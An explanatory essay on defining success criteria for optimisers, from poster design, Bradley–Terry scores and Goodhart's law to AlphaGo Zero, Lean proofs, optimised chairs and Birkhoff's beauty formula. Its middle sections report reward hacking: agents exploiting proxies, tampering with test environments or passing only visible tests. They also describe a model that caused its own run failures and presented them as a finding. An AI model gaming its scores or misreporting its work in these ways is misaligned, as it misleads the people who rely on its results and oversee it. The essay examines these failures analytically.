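# How to specify success for an optimiser when no objective metric exists

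## What an optimiser needs to be told

An optimiser is any procedure that searches a set of candidates for the one that scores best. Examples include plant breeding, a program that tries a million bridge designs, and the training of a chatbot, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score higher. Every optimiser has to be given a criterion for deciding which of two candidates is better. In a board game the rules define it, and in structural engineering it can be measured physically. No agreed measure exists for a melody, a picture, a short story or a chatbot's manner, so people who want to optimise these have to find a substitute. The American mathematician George Birkhoff published a formula for beauty in 1933, and companies now train image and text generators on the recorded preferences of large numbers of people. Both approaches are difficult because an optimiser returns whatever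 scores best, whether or not anyone would want it.

### Candidates, search and criterion

Besides the criterion, an optimiser has a set of candidates and a way of making new ones. Evolutionary methods mutate and recombine the best candidates so far. Gradient descent takes many small steps, each in the direction that improves the score fastest. Reinforcement learning tries actions and makes those that earned a high score more likely. When the criterion is a number, engineers call it an objective function, evolutionary computing researchers call it a fitness function, and reinforcement learning researchers call it a reward. But many searches can run without a number, using only judgements that one candidate is better than another.

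Suppose a designer has to set all the text of a concert poster in one size and has four sizes to choose from (the figures are invented):

| Type size (points) | Lines that fit | Readable from |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 60 | 6 m |
| 48 | 30 | 12 m |
| 72 | 20 | 18 m |
| 96 | 15 | 24 m |

If the criterion is reading distance, 96 points is best, and if it is the amount of text, 24 is best. If the poster has to fit all 25 lines of the programme and be readable from as far away as possible, 48 is best. Only the criterion changes between these cases. The candidates are the same, and the search still consists of looking down a column.

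Now the designer pins up all four and says that 72 looks right. None of the three criteria gives that answer, and the designer may be able to explain it only by saying "it has more presence". In *Computational Design with Crowds*, Koyama and Igarashi (2018) write this kind of problem as a formula. A design x is a list of slider settings, a "goodness function" g(x) gives its appeal as a number, and the task is to find the x that makes g(x) largest. They include posters among the cases it covers. The rest of the formula is routine, but for an aesthetic goal g exists only in designers' heads.

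### How a criterion can be missing

The designer with the 72-point poster can recognise quality but cannot describe it. This is the most hopeful situation because there is something definite to find. If we show the designer enough posters and record the reactions, the estimate of g should improve with each one.

Success is harder to specify for a committee, because its members may want different things. The promoter wants the band's name legible from across the street, and the venue wants the full programme and the ticket conditions. Both can state their criterion exactly, but their criteria favour different posters. Asking more questions would only measure the disagreement more precisely, and somebody would still have to decide whose wishes count, and for how much. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes the same problem on a larger scale. Nearly everyone values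 truthfulness and ethical behaviour, but individuals and cultures disagree about what these are. Koyama and Igarashi avoid the problem by assuming that a crowd shares a "general" preference, with small individual differences around it.

There may also be no function that matches the designer's preferences. Suppose the designer prefers 72 to 48, 48 to 96, and 96 to 72. No function g fits those answers, since g(72) would have to be larger than itself. According to Maier and colleagues, even a single person rarely has a coherent utility function, and experiments find systematic violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the conditions under which a person's choices amount to maximising a number. One of these axioms rules out circular preferences like the designer's. They conclude that any approach based purely on maximisation must therefore eventually fail, which seems too strong. Someone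 with circular preferences among the best three posters may still reject the other thousand every time, so an optimiser that narrows the choice to those three is still useful.

When replies contradict each other, it is hard to tell from the replies alone whether they came from a tired person with a definite taste, two people with different tastes, or someone who had no view until the question came up.

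Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, used the term "wicked problems" for social policy tasks that inherently lack a criterion of success, such as deciding where to run a road or what to do about crime. Unlike an equation, a plan for a road has no right answer that tells the planner when to stop. People with different interests judge it better or worse, and the planner stops when time, money or patience runs out. Rittel and Webber argued that in a society with many values, it makes no sense to talk of "optimal solutions" to such problems without severe qualifications. Designing a poster also has no true-or-false answer and no stopping rule, but nobody has to live with the failed attempts, as they would with a road, so an optimiser can try thousands.

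### Ways to fill the gap

People have filled the gap in five main ways:

- Write a formula. Someone who thinks they know what makes a poster good adds up contrast and white space and subtracts a penalty for every extra typeface. A computer can then score a million posters for almost nothing, and the scores are wrong wherever the author of the formula was wrong.
- Ask for scores. People rate each poster from 1 to 10, which is simple but demands a steady sense of what a 7 is.
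- Ask for comparisons. People see two posters and pick the better one. Koyama and Igarashi expect this to work better for someone who has not seen the alternatives.
- Watch behaviour. Count the passers-by who stop, or the tickets sold. Nobody has to answer a question, but people stop in front of posters for all sorts of reasons.
- Write a rubric, a list of criteria against which a judge checks the output one by one. Can a reader find the date? Does the eye reach the band's name first?

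Each of these yields a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the criterion people care about.

A model judge can use the rubric to compare or score outputs in place of a person. It is a language model, or a model that handles both images and text. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) prints the instructions for one. The judge reads another model's written reasoning on a coding task and gives separate marks from 0 to 5 on three points, one of which is whether the reasoning predicts what the automatic checker will accept. No mention of the checker earns 0, an explicit prediction earns 3, and a detailed prediction with reasons specific to that checker earns 5. The judge may not give credit for anything that appears only in the submitted solution. Much of a rubric consists of rules like this, which exclude interpretations that a human colleague would probably never have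 tried.

### From comparisons to scores

Comparisons come as a heap of wins and losses, and most optimisers want a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who presented it in 1952 (Ernst Zermelo had worked on the same model in the 1920s). It gives each candidate a score s and ties the scores to the chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

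Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose 100 people compare the 72-point poster with the 48-point one and 75 of them prefer the larger type. The odds are 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. Solving the formula for the gap in score gives the natural logarithm of the odds, which here is ln 3, or about 1.10.

The scores also predict the results for pairs that nobody has compared. If the 48-point poster also beats the 24-point one 75% of the time, the 72-point poster's score is 2.20 higher than the 24-point poster's. That gives odds of 9 to 1, so the 72-point poster should beat the 24-point one 90% of the time. Real answers don't fit together this neatly, so a computer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

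Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players, rest on the same idea with a different ruler. The formula in common use today replaces exp with powers of ten and divides the gap by 400:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(RA − RB)/400))

A gap of 400 Elo points gives the stronger side odds of ten to one, so it wins about 91% of the time. One unit of Bradley–Terry score equals 400/ln 10, or roughly 174 Elo points.

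| Win rate | Odds | Bradley–Terry gap | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 | 70 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 91% | 10 to 1 | 2.30 | 400 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 798 |

The scores carry less information than they appear to. Only the gaps between them affect the model's predictions, so adding 1,000 to every poster's score changes no prediction, and the best of four ugly posters can have the same score as the best of four handsome ones. If a crowd prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the three get nearly equal scores. A 60% win rate for A over B gives a gap of 0.41 whether everyone mildly prefers A or 60% of people love A and the rest can't stand it. The model suits a taste that people share but cannot put into words. If a committee is divided, the model still produces a single ranking that doesn't show the division.

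Four posters need only four scores, but a chatbot can produce more answers than anyone could ever compare, so a neural network computes the score from the answer itself. This network, called a reward model, is trained on human judgements to predict how people would judge a new candidate. The system whose outputs it scores during training is called the policy, which is a rule for producing outputs. A reward model has to infer the criterion from many examples of people's choices, whereas a model judge with a rubric is given the criterion in writing.

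### When the proxy becomes the target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Anyone who selects hard on a stand-in for what they want also selects for cases where the stand-in is wrong. Posters that make people stop may well be better on average, but the one in a million that makes the most people stop probably does so for some other reason, such as advertising free beer.

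How much damage this does depends on the mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the mildest case, in which the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both with the familiar bell-shaped distribution. The real gain to expect is then the apparent gain multiplied by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of every apparent improvement is real. The proxy promises too much, but pushing it further never makes things worse on average.

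*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes four outcomes of pushing a proxy towards its maximum. In the first, the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its own maximum. In the second, which the paper calls benign, the proxy becomes less and less informative but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak case, the link between the two fades and further optimisation achieves nothing. In the strong case, the goal declines. According to Maier and colleagues' summary of the mathematics, the outcome seems to depend on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme quality. For example, if a superb poster is only a little better than a good one, but a few odd posters get scores far higher than they deserve, those odd posters will rank at the top.

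Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy so far that it keeps rising while the quality it stood for stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues measured it in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human. Its verdicts on pairs of answers served to train smaller reward models, and the experimenters then optimised against the small ones. One of their two methods was best-of-n: generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The large model's score, which they call the gold score, first rose and then fell, and for best-of-n it followed

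gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have drifted from the policy's original outputs, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, so an optimiser that goes twice as far as the best stopping point loses everything it gained. The experiment used a network in place of a human, so the curve shows how two models' scores diverge, and people may be easier or harder to fool than that network.

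A system is reward hacking when it scores well by exploiting a flaw in the proxy. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a trained agent circled endlessly to collect checkpoint rewards and never finished the race. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term for several different behaviours, including fooling a learned reward model, passing only the visible tests, tampering with the environment in which the tests run, and neglecting whatever nobody measures. It also cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a sibling model tuned by reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The survey treats this comparison, which covers a single model family, as suggestive.

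An optimiser can hack a metric without causing the drop in real performance seen in the worst over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an experiment by Wahi in which changing a model's prompt raised its score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score measured how well the model's stated reasons matched the expected ones. The new prompt had led the model to mimic the right vocabulary, but its precision in identifying defects did not improve.

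Sources disagree about whether too much optimisation always ends badly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, finds the rise and fall in real quality remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes, and concludes that too much training on a flawed scoring system will eventually lower real quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the counterexample of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. The proxy still ranks every candidate correctly, so best-of-n can sample any number of them without harm. The harm from a flawed proxy therefore depends on whether it misranks the candidates that the search will reach.

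A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that when policies can vary continuously, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and useless ones that score all policies alike. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem. For a finite list of policies, under a mild condition, an imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists. Choosing among four posters resembles the finite case, but training a neural network does not, because the network's settings vary continuously. The theorem shows only that a harmful change of policy exists, and a given search may never make it. But Maier and colleagues point out that nobody can work out in advance when further optimisation will become harmful, because that would require the true goal in mathematical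 form, and people use a proxy because they don't have one. They recommend stopping early, with a margin.

More human judgements raise the peak, but slowly. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons their reward models hardly beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each. The peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fits almost as well (it explains 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2%), so the exact form is uncertain, but a straight line explains only 57.1%. If the gain is proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak by about 40%.

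## Go and a load-bearing chair: criteria from rules and from physics

Some criteria need no proxy. The rules of Go determine who has won, and the equations of elasticity give the distance a chair will bend under a load, so however hard an optimiser searches, a better score still means more wins or a stiffer chair. But people had to make decisions before either search could start, and they may not want even the stiffest chair that physics allows.

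### Winning at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever holds more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning partly from records of human experts' games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves.

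The only judgement that entered its training was the result of each game, +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Nobody scored the two hundred or so moves in between, so the training had to spread the result back over them:

1. A neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move, plus a value v between −1 and +1, which estimates the final result for the player about to move.
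2. Before every move, a search program uses these estimates to look ahead through the most promising continuations, and picks the move that comes out best.
3. At the end, a program counts the board. Every position in the game gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not.
4. Training nudges the network so that v comes closer to z and the move probabilities come closer to the search's choices. The improved network then makes the search stronger in the next games.

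The error in the value is (z − v)². If the network values a position at 0.4, the error is 0.36 when the player wins and 1.96 when the player loses. A single label may be unfair, since a brilliant move in a lost game still gets −1, but this averages out over many games. If players win 70% of games from positions like this one, the value with the smallest average error is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is the average result.

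Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who only plays a champion gets −1 every time and learns nothing from it. A program playing its equal wins about half its games, so each result is informative. AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman level in a couple of days and five million games. A person who took one minute to judge each game would need nine and a half years without sleep. The program that scores the board takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer for the same position.

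Silver and colleagues also tried agreement with experts as a criterion. They trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but it played worse. Expert moves are a proxy for good moves, and Go didn't need a proxy because its rules already determine who wins.

Even in Go, people first had to make the criterion precise. Club players end a game by agreeing which stones are dead, so the programmers used a version of the rules that lets a computer score the board without any agreement. They also gave White 7.5 points for moving second, and the half point rules out draws. Chess allows draws, so *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) counted a draw as 0 when it extended the method to other games.

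Judging each game exactly is also not enough to judge the player. A team led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave later trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that also learned by self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, using a strategy that human experts could learn and repeat. KataGo's millions of training games were all scored correctly, but almost none included that strategy.

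### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics now has a criterion similar to the board count in Go. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician can write definitions, a statement and a proof, and a checker accepts the proof only if every step follows. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, credits recent AI with making it possible for ordinary mathematicians to verify their own papers this way. For an optimiser, acceptance can count as 1 and rejection as 0. Unlike in Go, the difficulty of a theorem doesn't adjust to the optimiser's skill. If the checker rejects every attempt, all the scores are 0 and the optimiser has nothing to learn from.

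On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers of new mathematics by an unreleased model, around 45% of them with Lean code. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. That same autumn, Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the company Axiom produced one of the classification of finite simple groups.

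The checker can't verify that the statement is the one people cared about. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example in two lines of code. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n if n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the obvious way of typing the theorem gives a statement that Lean accepts as well-formed but that is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

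That mistake is fairly harmless, since no proof of a false statement will pass. It is worse to write a true statement that is easier than the intended one, because its proof will pass. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, not the conjecture itself. To confirm the statement of Axiom's classification, a reader has to get through about 5,600 lines of definitions. In Xena's view, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

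Lean's acceptance also doesn't make a proof worth reading. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's theorem is 13 million lines long. Lean can't score exposition or citations, both of which OpenAI promised to improve in future releases.

### The stiffest chair for the material

An engineer who wants a light, stiff chair can find its shape with topology optimisation, which starts from a block of material and calculates which parts to keep.

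1. Divide the block into small cells, thousands of them for a flat outline and often millions for a solid object.
2. Fix the points where the chair meets the floor, and put forces on the seat and the backrest.
3. Give each cell a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). If the chair may use 40% of the block, start with 0.4 everywhere.
4. Compute how far every point moves under the load.
5. For each cell, compute how much stiffer the chair would become with slightly more material there. Move material from the cells where it does little to the cells where it does a lot.
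6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the shape stops changing.

As a formula, the task is to

minimise C(ρ) = fᵀu, where K(ρ)u = f, subject to Σ vₑρₑ ≤ V and 0 ≤ ρₑ ≤ 1

Here ρₑ is the density of cell e, vₑ is its volume, and V is the material limit. f lists the forces and u lists how far the points move. The stiffness matrix K turns movements into forces. The compliance C is the sum over the chair of each force times the distance its point moves, so a low C means a stiff chair.

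Nobody can build a chair out of half-dense cells, so engineers usually make a cell's stiffness proportional to the cube of its density. A cell at 0.5 then uses half the material of a solid cell but gives only an eighth of the stiffness, which leads the optimiser to make nearly every cell solid or empty.

An invented chair with two cells shows the trade. A rigid seat rests on two posts. The sitter weighs 4 units and sits a quarter of the way along from the left post, so the left post carries 3 units and the right post 1. To keep the sums easy, let a post's stiffness equal its density, and let the two densities add up to 1. Each post sinks by its load divided by its density, which gives

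C = 3²/ρ(left) + 1²/ρ(right)

| Density left / right | C, sitter near the left post | C, sitter near the right post |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 / 0.75 | 37.3 | 16 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.75 / 0.25 | 16 | 37.3 |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 20 | 91.1 |

With the sitter on the left, the best split is 0.75 to 0.25. The optimiser finds it by comparing how much a little extra material in each post would lower C. It starts with equal posts, where adding material on the left lowers C nine times as much as adding the same amount on the right, so it moves material left. It stops at 0.75 and 0.25, where extra material would lower C equally in either post.

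The last column of the table shows that if the sitter shifts over, the chair that was best has nearly twice the compliance of the plain one with equal posts. If the designer had asked for the lowest average compliance over both positions, the chair with equal posts would have been best. The arithmetic is exact in every case, but which chair is best depends on where somebody decided the sitter would sit.

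The designer also sets the material limit, without which a solid block would always be the stiffest answer. Someone also chose stiffness as the aim, and by that criterion a cushion makes a chair much worse. Loos, van der Wolk and colleagues (2022), in *Towards intentional aesthetics within topology optimization by applying the principle of unity-in-variety*, used this freedom to get chairs of different shapes by moving the fixed points and the forces and changing the share of material.

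### What stiffness leaves out

The Dutch designer Joris Laarman used topology optimisation for his "bone chair", which several museums hold in their permanent collections. But Loos and colleagues at Delft University of Technology think that when optimised designs look good, it is largely a coincidence. Their paper *Structural optimality vs aesthetics* says that a form can be structurally excellent and still not appeal to users.

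The Delft team used an old design principle called unity in variety. Variety is how much the parts of a design differ, and unity is how well they seem to belong together. People are supposed to like a design best when the two are balanced. Optimised shapes tend to be full of odd struts and holes, so the team predicted that more unity would improve them.

The team generated flat outlines of chairs and of beams fixed to a wall, picked six of each, and edited copies by hand in a drawing program. In some copies they made the struts evenly thick, and in others they balanced the solid areas against the holes or made the struts run smoothly through the joints. They never gave the optimiser the principle. Then 37 students and recent graduates saw each original next to its edited copy and rated which was more beautiful on a scale from −3 to 3. They preferred the edited shape in 11 of the 12 pairs.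 The average preference was 1.3 points for chairs and 0.5 for beams.

More than half of the participants had studied these design principles, which could have biased the result, but the participants who had not studied them leaned the same way on all 12 pairs. Comfort is a bigger worry, because comments from ten people suggested that it had influenced their judgements of beauty, even though a separate question asked about it. The team also chose to edit the shapes that each principle would change most, so the experiment shows the effect the edits can have in favourable cases.

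Balance may also not explain the votes. In nine of the 11 winning pairs, the edit raised unity and lowered variety, as one would expect if people just like plainer shapes. Loos and colleagues reply that even the edited shapes were more varied than everyday products. That may be right, but it doesn't settle how far one can simplify a chair before it becomes dull.

The edits probably made the chairs weaker, so the next step would be to let the optimiser handle both goals at once. One could minimise

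C(ρ) + λD(ρ)

where D measures the lack of unity and λ sets how much stiffness to give up for it. Parts of D exist already. Engineers can control the thickness of members, often to make them sturdier or easier to manufacture, and a limit on material in each neighbourhood might keep solid and empty areas in balance. Smooth continuation through joints is harder, because it depends on the whole shape. But even with a perfect D, no measurement of the chair would give λ. Someone has to decide how much extra bending a nicer chair is worth.

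Hols (2024), in *Intentional Aesthetics in 3D Generative Design*, studied the question for solid objects. People viewed generated designs through a virtual-reality headset and talked about them, and Hols drew five guidelines from the conversations: symmetry, balance, continuing lines, simplicity and a structure that looks logical for its function. In a survey of 90 people, respondents tended to prefer designs that showed more of these qualities. The shape an optimiser returns is already logical for carrying its load, but people wanted to be able to see that logic.

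A designer can also keep the two goals separate and give only the measured one to the machine. Saadi, Chong and Yang (2024), in *The effect of targeting both quantitative and qualitative objectives*, ran a laboratory experiment at MIT in which 34 participants worked on a design task with a measured goal and an aesthetic one, with and without a generative design tool. With the tool, their designs varied more in appearance and covered more of the range of possible trade-offs. Participants said that handing over the measured goal left them free to think about the aesthetic one. But more varied designs don't necessarily look better, and according to another write-up of the experiment, designs made without the tool scored higher on the measured goal. Delegating that goal may have helped participants explore more designs without improving their scores on it.

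### What makes an answer easy to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that some answers are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku takes a while to solve but only moments to check. Other answers are easier to propose than to check. Anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether it is good for people. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which says that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

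Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. The problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons has all five, and Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems of this kind by proposing, scoring and improving candidates.

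| Wei's condition | Go | The chair | A poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth | Yes, the rules name the winner | Yes for stiffness under a given load, no for looks | No, good readers disagree |
| Fast | Yes, once the game is over | Seconds for a flat outline, far longer for a detailed solid | A minute to read, though opinions change on rereading |
| Many at once | Yes | Yes, with more computers | Only with more readers, or a model judge |
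| Low noise | Exact for the game, noisy for any single move | Low, if the load resembles real use | High |
| Ranked by degree | Only as a win rate over many games | Yes, compliance is a number | Only after people score or compare |

Go falls short on the last condition, and Wei's remedy is to average many yes-or-no results, as AlphaGo Zero did. Some tasks also become easier to check if somebody prepares for it, for example by writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or a good set of tests for a program. The nearest equivalent for the poem is a rubric, but readers who disagree about poems will probably disagree about the rubric too.

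Andrej Karpathy makes a similar argument in *Verifiability*, with three conditions. The task must be resettable, so that the system can start again, efficient, so that it can make many attempts, and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each attempt. He says that older software automated what people could specify, while AI automates what they can verify. AI has to improve at other tasks by generalising from verifiable ones, or by weaker means such as imitation.

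Karpathy's conditions are looser than Wei's, which matters for tasks that depend on taste. Writing poems meets all three conditions if a program scores each poem by counting its syllables. The system can start over, write a million poems and get a score for each, but a syllable count doesn't measure how good a poem is. Karpathy's own examples of verifiable tasks include the amount of time people spend watching videos. A computer can measure that exactly, but it is a proxy for what the viewers wanted. Wei's requirements of agreement and low noise are meant to exclude such cases.

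### Does trainability follow verifiability?

Go and the 2026 mathematics results fit the law well. Wei also points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people proposed, and that most of those were easy to check. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Wei adds, a benchmark that was hard to check would be unlikely to become popular, so the record contains few of the tasks where AI is supposed to lag.

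The research group Epoch AI has tried to fill that gap by testing models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model had about as much context as a new employee would have, one attempt per task and no human help. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

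Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer made a simple one.

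In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including two newer ones, and again none met the standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On Epoch's work, graded by hand, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. So models that tie on tasks that are easy to score can still differ widely on tasks that are hard to score.

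That 82% also counts against the law. The best Claude model's average rose by 17 points between the October and November reports, even though a person has to grade the work. Epoch had already dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged a video that Fable 5.2 made from a single prompt to be at the level of a human expert, though this is one writer's opinion of one video. Models have also improved at short fiction, which has no answer key.

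Some easily checked tasks remain hard. The computer game Slay the Spire has a clear win or loss at the end of every run. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at the base difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model wins 20%, against an estimated 85% for top human players. This is consistent with the law, which concerns what training could achieve, because these models may not have been trained on the game. But it means the law is little help in predicting how good a model will be at any given moment. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows the same unevenness between two fields with good automatic checks, as Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software.

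None of this isolates the effect of verifiability. Epoch's open-ended tasks also need more context and more steps than a benchmark question, and any of these differences could explain the low marks. "Proportional" is too strong a word when nobody has a unit for either quantity. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a fast, exact check makes training much easier. It doesn't show that a task without one is out of reach, because developers can train on a proxy, either human judgements or a model that imitates them. They then have to worry about what the proxy rewards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will mark highly, but is bad at working out what the user wanted.

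## Birkhoff's formula for beauty

Someone who has neither rules nor physics to supply a criterion can still write one down. George Birkhoff did this for beauty before electronic computers existed to make use of it. Music had made him wonder why some patterns of notes please more than others, and almost thirty years later he published his answer in *Aesthetic Measure* (1933), a single formula for polygons, vases, melodies and poems:

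M = O / C

M is the aesthetic measure, O is the order in the object and C is its complexity. According to *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure* (Douchová, 2015), Birkhoff thought that perceiving anything takes an effort of attention, which grows with complexity, and that order compensates for this effort. *Complexity and Aesthetic Preference for Diverse Visual Stimuli* (Nadal Roberts, 2007) reports that Birkhoff compared this to a business, whose success depends on the return relative to the investment.

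Birkhoff had to define O and C separately for each class of objects, and he considered the choice of definitions to be the basic problem of aesthetics. He left out usefulness and anything else a viewer might associate with the object. For polygons, he also ignored colour and material.

### Scoring a polygon

For polygons the formula becomes

M = (V + E + R + HV − F) / C

- C is the number of straight lines on which the sides lie. A six-pointed star has twelve sides, but they lie on six lines.
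- V is 1 if the left half mirrors the right half, and 0 otherwise.
- E is 1 if the shape looks securely balanced, 0 if it looks precarious and −1 if it looks ready to topple, depending on where its centre of gravity falls.
- R is for rotation. If a shape with mirror symmetry looks the same in q positions during a full turn, R is q/2, up to a maximum of 3.
- HV is 2 if all the sides are horizontal or vertical, 1 if they fit certain slanted grids, and 0 otherwise.
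- F is a penalty of 1 for one fault and 2 for more. Faults include very sharp angles, corners that nearly touch, sides in too many directions and a lack of any symmetry.

An upright square has mirror symmetry and balance, so V and E are both 1. It looks the same in four positions, so R is 2. Its sides are all horizontal or vertical, so HV is 2, and it has no faults. Order is therefore 6, complexity is 4, and M is 1.5.

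One example of an irregular polygon is a triangle with a base 6 units long and a peak 4 units above the base, 2 units in from the left end. It has no symmetry, so V and R are 0. Its centre of gravity lies above the base, about 2.7 units from the left end, so E is 1. HV is 0 because the sides fit no grid. The triangle has two faults, its lack of symmetry and its three sides in unrelated directions, so F is 2. Order is 1 − 2 = −1, and M is −1/3.

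| Shape | V | E | R | HV | F | C | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.50 |
| Equilateral triangle | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.17 |
| Six-pointed star | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Irregular triangle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −0.33 |

An optimiser that searched all polygons for the highest M would return the upright square. Order can't exceed 7, so a shape whose sides lie on five or more lines scores at most 7/5, or 1.4. Triangles score at most 1.17, and the square scores highest among four-sided shapes. Birkhoff himself called it a "theorem" that the square is the best polygon, and added that such mathematics "becomes a mere game if carried too far".

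### What people liked

Birkhoff didn't test his formula on people, but psychologists soon did. They typically showed volunteers a set of shapes, asked which they liked, and compared the answers with M. Douchová concludes that none of these experiments confirmed the formula. Johnson, McCormack and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Aesthetics and Fitness Measures in Evolutionary Art Systems*, count two early papers in its favour and four against. Van Geert and Wagemans (2018), in *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation*, find no convincing evidence for it.

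Harold McWhinnie, who reviewed the experiments in 1968, pointed out that they measured what people liked, whereas Birkhoff wanted to judge the object apart from personal associations. This distinction protects the theory but makes it very hard to test, since nobody can look at a shape without associations. The distinction also does not help a designer who wants an optimiser to produce things that people like.

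The psychologist Hans Eysenck thought that experiments should decide both what counts as order and complexity and how the two combine. In 1941 he had people sort Birkhoff's polygons by preference. (Johnson and colleagues put the number of participants at 11,000, which looks too high for a sorting task in 1941.) M correlated only weakly with people's preferences. Shapes did better if they had more order, as Birkhoff expected, but also if they were more complex. Eysenck therefore proposed

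M = O × C

With Birkhoff's own counts, the star now scores 36 and the square 24. A 1968 experiment by Eisenman and Gellens came close to comparing the two formulas directly, because it varied symmetry and the number of corners separately. People strongly preferred complex symmetric figures, as expected from multiplying by complexity. Dividing by complexity should have made simple symmetric figures the favourites.

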